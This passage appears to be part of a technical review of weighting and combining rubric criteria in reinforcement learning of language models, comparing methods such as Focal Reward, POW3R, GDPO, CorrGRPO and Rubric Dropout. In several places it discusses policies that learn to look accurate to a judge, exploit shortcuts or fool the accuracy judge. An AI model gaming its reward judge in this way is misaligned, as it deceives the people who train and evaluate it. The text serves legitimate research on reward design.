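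From 2009, American breeders could use DNA to predict a young animal's genetic merit without waiting for records of its daughters. *Changes in Genetic Selection Differentials and Generation Intervals in US Holstein Dairy Cattle* (García-Ruiz et al., 2016) reports that yearly genetic gain then rose by about 50% to 100% for yield, but three- to fourfold for traits of low heritability, including fertility and lifespan. Generations also became shorter, as the average age of the fathers of breeding bulls fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. Shorter generations speed up gains in every trait, so they do not explain why the traits hardest to measure gained most.

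The main American selection index had also given weight to fertility since 2003, and without that weight the DNA predictions would have improved fertility less. The comparison with language models is limited because a policy can learn to look accurate to a judge, whereas a cow cannot learn to look fertile to a DNA test.

### Shifting weight as the policy improves

Some methods keep the judge unchanged and shift weight toward criteria on which the policy can still improve. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far the policy already satisfies each criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the highest-reward responses counting more in the estimate. It then multiplies each criterion's weight by roughly (1 − satisfaction)² and rescales the weights to keep their total constant.

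Across three policies and six benchmarks, the method beat the best fixed weighting every time, by an average of 1.4 to 2.5 points. It also raised scores on criteria that the untrained policy had met poorly. This is good evidence that training with fixed weights wastes effort on criteria with little room for improvement.

It is less clear whether the method helps a poorly detected quality, because the judge's own scores determine the apparent headroom. Suppose 90% of answers are clear and half are accurate. With perfect yes/no verdicts, and ignoring the extra influence of high-reward responses, the method would multiply clarity's weight by 0.01 and accuracy's by 0.25, a 25-fold relative gain for accuracy. The judges in the earlier example, with a J of 0.90 for clarity and 0.20 for accuracy, would pass 86% of answers on clarity and 80% on accuracy. Accuracy's relative weight would then only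 double, and clarity's effective weight would still be more than twice accuracy's.

POW3R, which Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's current responses differ. Evaluation still uses the designer's original weights. POW3R outperformed ordinary rubric rewards in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. Later results are mixed. Yazdani and colleagues found that it beat ordinary GRPO by about 0.9 points, and an imitation of it in *RuACT* gained 0.8 points with the larger policy. Yang and colleagues found that this kind of reweighting did worse than ordinary training.

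Judge noise may be part of the reason, because it can look like useful separation. The variance of yes/no verdicts is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that pass. If a perfect judge passes 80% of answers on one criterion, its verdicts have a variance of 0.16, all of which reflects real differences. The accuracy judge with a J of 0.20 also passes 80% of answers when half of them are accurate, so its verdicts have the same variance. But real differences in accuracy contribute only J² × 0.25 = 0.01, and the other 0.15 is error. A method that uses only one verdict per response would treat the two criteria alike. If the judge instead passed each answer at random with a 50% chance, the variance would rise to 0.25 and the criterion would look more useful than either.

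The filter in *RuACT* has the same weakness. It keeps a criterion if at least one verdict differs from the others. Suppose all eight responses fail a narrow criterion and the judge wrongly passes each with probability 0.1. The chance that the filter keeps the criterion is then 57%. Repeating the verdicts, as in *RAR²*, would expose such random differences, but not mistakes the judge makes every time.

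### Changing how the reward combines criteria

Criteria can also count unequally because their scores have different ranges, as in the tool-calling experiment of He and colleagues. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the same reward ranges in *GDPO*, with 0 or 1 for format and −3 to 3 for correctness. GDPO standardises each reward separately within the group before adding them, then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. A small made-up group shows how GDPO differs from ordinary GRPO and from CorrGRPO, the method of Hu and colleagues. The last three columns give each response's advantage under the three methods, treating this group as the whole batch.

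| Response | Format | Correctness | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −3 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.77 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 2.47 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0.82 | 0 | 1.77 |
| D | 0 | −3 | −1.15 | −1.41 | −2.47 |

Correctness accounts for 9 of the 9.25 points of variance in the summed reward. Under GRPO, going from the worst to the best correctness score raises the advantage by 1.97, while getting the format right raises it by 0.33. GRPO therefore reinforces response C despite its broken format. GDPO gives the two rewards equal influence, so responses A and C both get an advantage of zero.

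CorrGRPO still favours correctness by 6 to 1. It divides the summed reward by a number based on the correlations between the rewards, so that the largest reward no longer dominates the divisor. This changes how strongly one prompt's responses affect training compared with another's, but not the balance between criteria within a prompt. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised a small model's rate of correct formatting from 76.3% with GRPO to 80.7%, and its tool-calling accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%. CorrGRPO improved on GRPO's average scores on four programming benchmarks by 0.8 to 4.2 points, depending on the size of the model.

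Neither method corrects the verdicts, and Hu and colleagues say that theirs does not fix biased rewards. Standardising can magnify a mistake. If 15 of 16 responses pass a criterion and the judge wrongly fails the last one, GDPO gives that response a standardised score of −3.9 on the criterion. The same error would have counted for much less in a raw sum.

Standardising also does not stop a model from learning the easier criterion first. Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, with a program scoring both criteria. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the models reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference. The program made no judgment errors, so a harder criterion can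 fall behind even without an unreliable judge.

A more effective change was to reward a short answer only if it was also correct. With GDPO, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a hard mathematics benchmark from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers grew from 0.2% to 12.3%. RLR³ uses a related rule, giving no reward to a response that fails an essential criterion.

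An unreliable judge weakens such a rule but does not make it useless. Suppose an answer earns credit for clarity only if the judge also passes it on accuracy, and half of the answers meet each criterion. With the two judges from the earlier example and independent errors, clarity raises the expected reward by 0.72 on average and accuracy raises it by 0.30. The ratio of clarity's effect to accuracy's falls from 4.5 to 2.4. However, an answer that fools the accuracy judge can now also earn the credit for clarity.

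Another way to stop criteria from competing is to train on them at different times. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, 2026) sorts HealthBench criteria into five classes, including accuracy, completeness and communication quality, and rewards one class in each stage. During the accuracy stage, the policy cannot make up for a wrong dose by writing clearly. Four policies, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, scored 0.011 to 0.026 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than with a summed reward. Each training step also took about half as long or less.

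Lan attributes the gain to higher variance, which was 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes and 0.10 for the summed reward. This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a uniform reduction in spread. Lan also found that the order of the classes affects stability and final performance. A later stage could undo some of what the policy learned about accuracy.

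Alternating the classes also does not make a weak judge reliable. When a Qwen3-4B judge trained a policy of the same size with alternating classes, it gave the final policy 0.84, while a Qwen3-32B judge gave it 0.66. With a summed reward, the scores were 0.85 and 0.63. In the main experiments, Qwen3-32B was both the training judge and the final judge, so some of the measured gains may reflect its errors.

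### Hiding criteria during training

Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with Rubric Dropout, which makes shortcuts less reliable by leaving a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, while always keeping at least three. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison is fair. The method mainly makes the reward less predictable for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion, and on average it does not change the criteria's relative weights.

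The table compares the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy with the full rubric and with about half the criteria hidden. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| | Medicine, full | Medicine, half hidden | Science, full | Science, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Late score | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

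Rubric Dropout, which hides criteria, reduced the late decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Stopping the full-rubric science run at its peak would have produced a better policy than continuing to step 600 with Rubric Dropout, provided the developer could find the peak.

Hiding criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates, because a shortcut still earns reward if any copy of the requirement remains. If half of the criteria are hidden, a requirement with three copies is fully hidden only about 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria as a block, which improved the reference score further. This still cannot remove a bias that affects every criterion. For example, if the judge favours long answers on all of them, the remaining criteria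 will still reward length.

### Matching corrections to causes

The table lists the main cause that each correction addresses and the problem it leaves.

| Correction | Cause it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting broad criteria | Insensitivity and some missing criteria | The new criteria may track quirks of the sample responses |
| Splitting saturated criteria, as in *RuACT* | Headroom and insensitivity | Noisy criteria can pass the filter |
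| Giving the judge an answer or source passage | Insensitivity | Someone must supply a correct reference |
| Adding penalties for known faults | Missing criteria | The judge may still not detect the faults |
| Program checks, as in RLR³ | Insensitivity and random error | Extraction mistakes, and criteria that no program can check |
| Repeating verdicts, as in *RAR²* | Random error | Mistakes that the judge makes every time |
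| Focal Reward | Headroom | Criteria that the judge wrongly treats as satisfied |
| POW3R | Headroom | Noise that looks like useful separation |
| GDPO | Scale | Errors in the verdicts, and differences in difficulty |
| CorrGRPO | Scale, in the size of updates | The balance between criteria within a prompt |
| Alternating between classes of criteria | Scale and competition between classes | A weak judge still overrates the policy |
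| Rubric Dropout | Bias that the policy exploits through particular criteria | Bias that affects the whole rubric |
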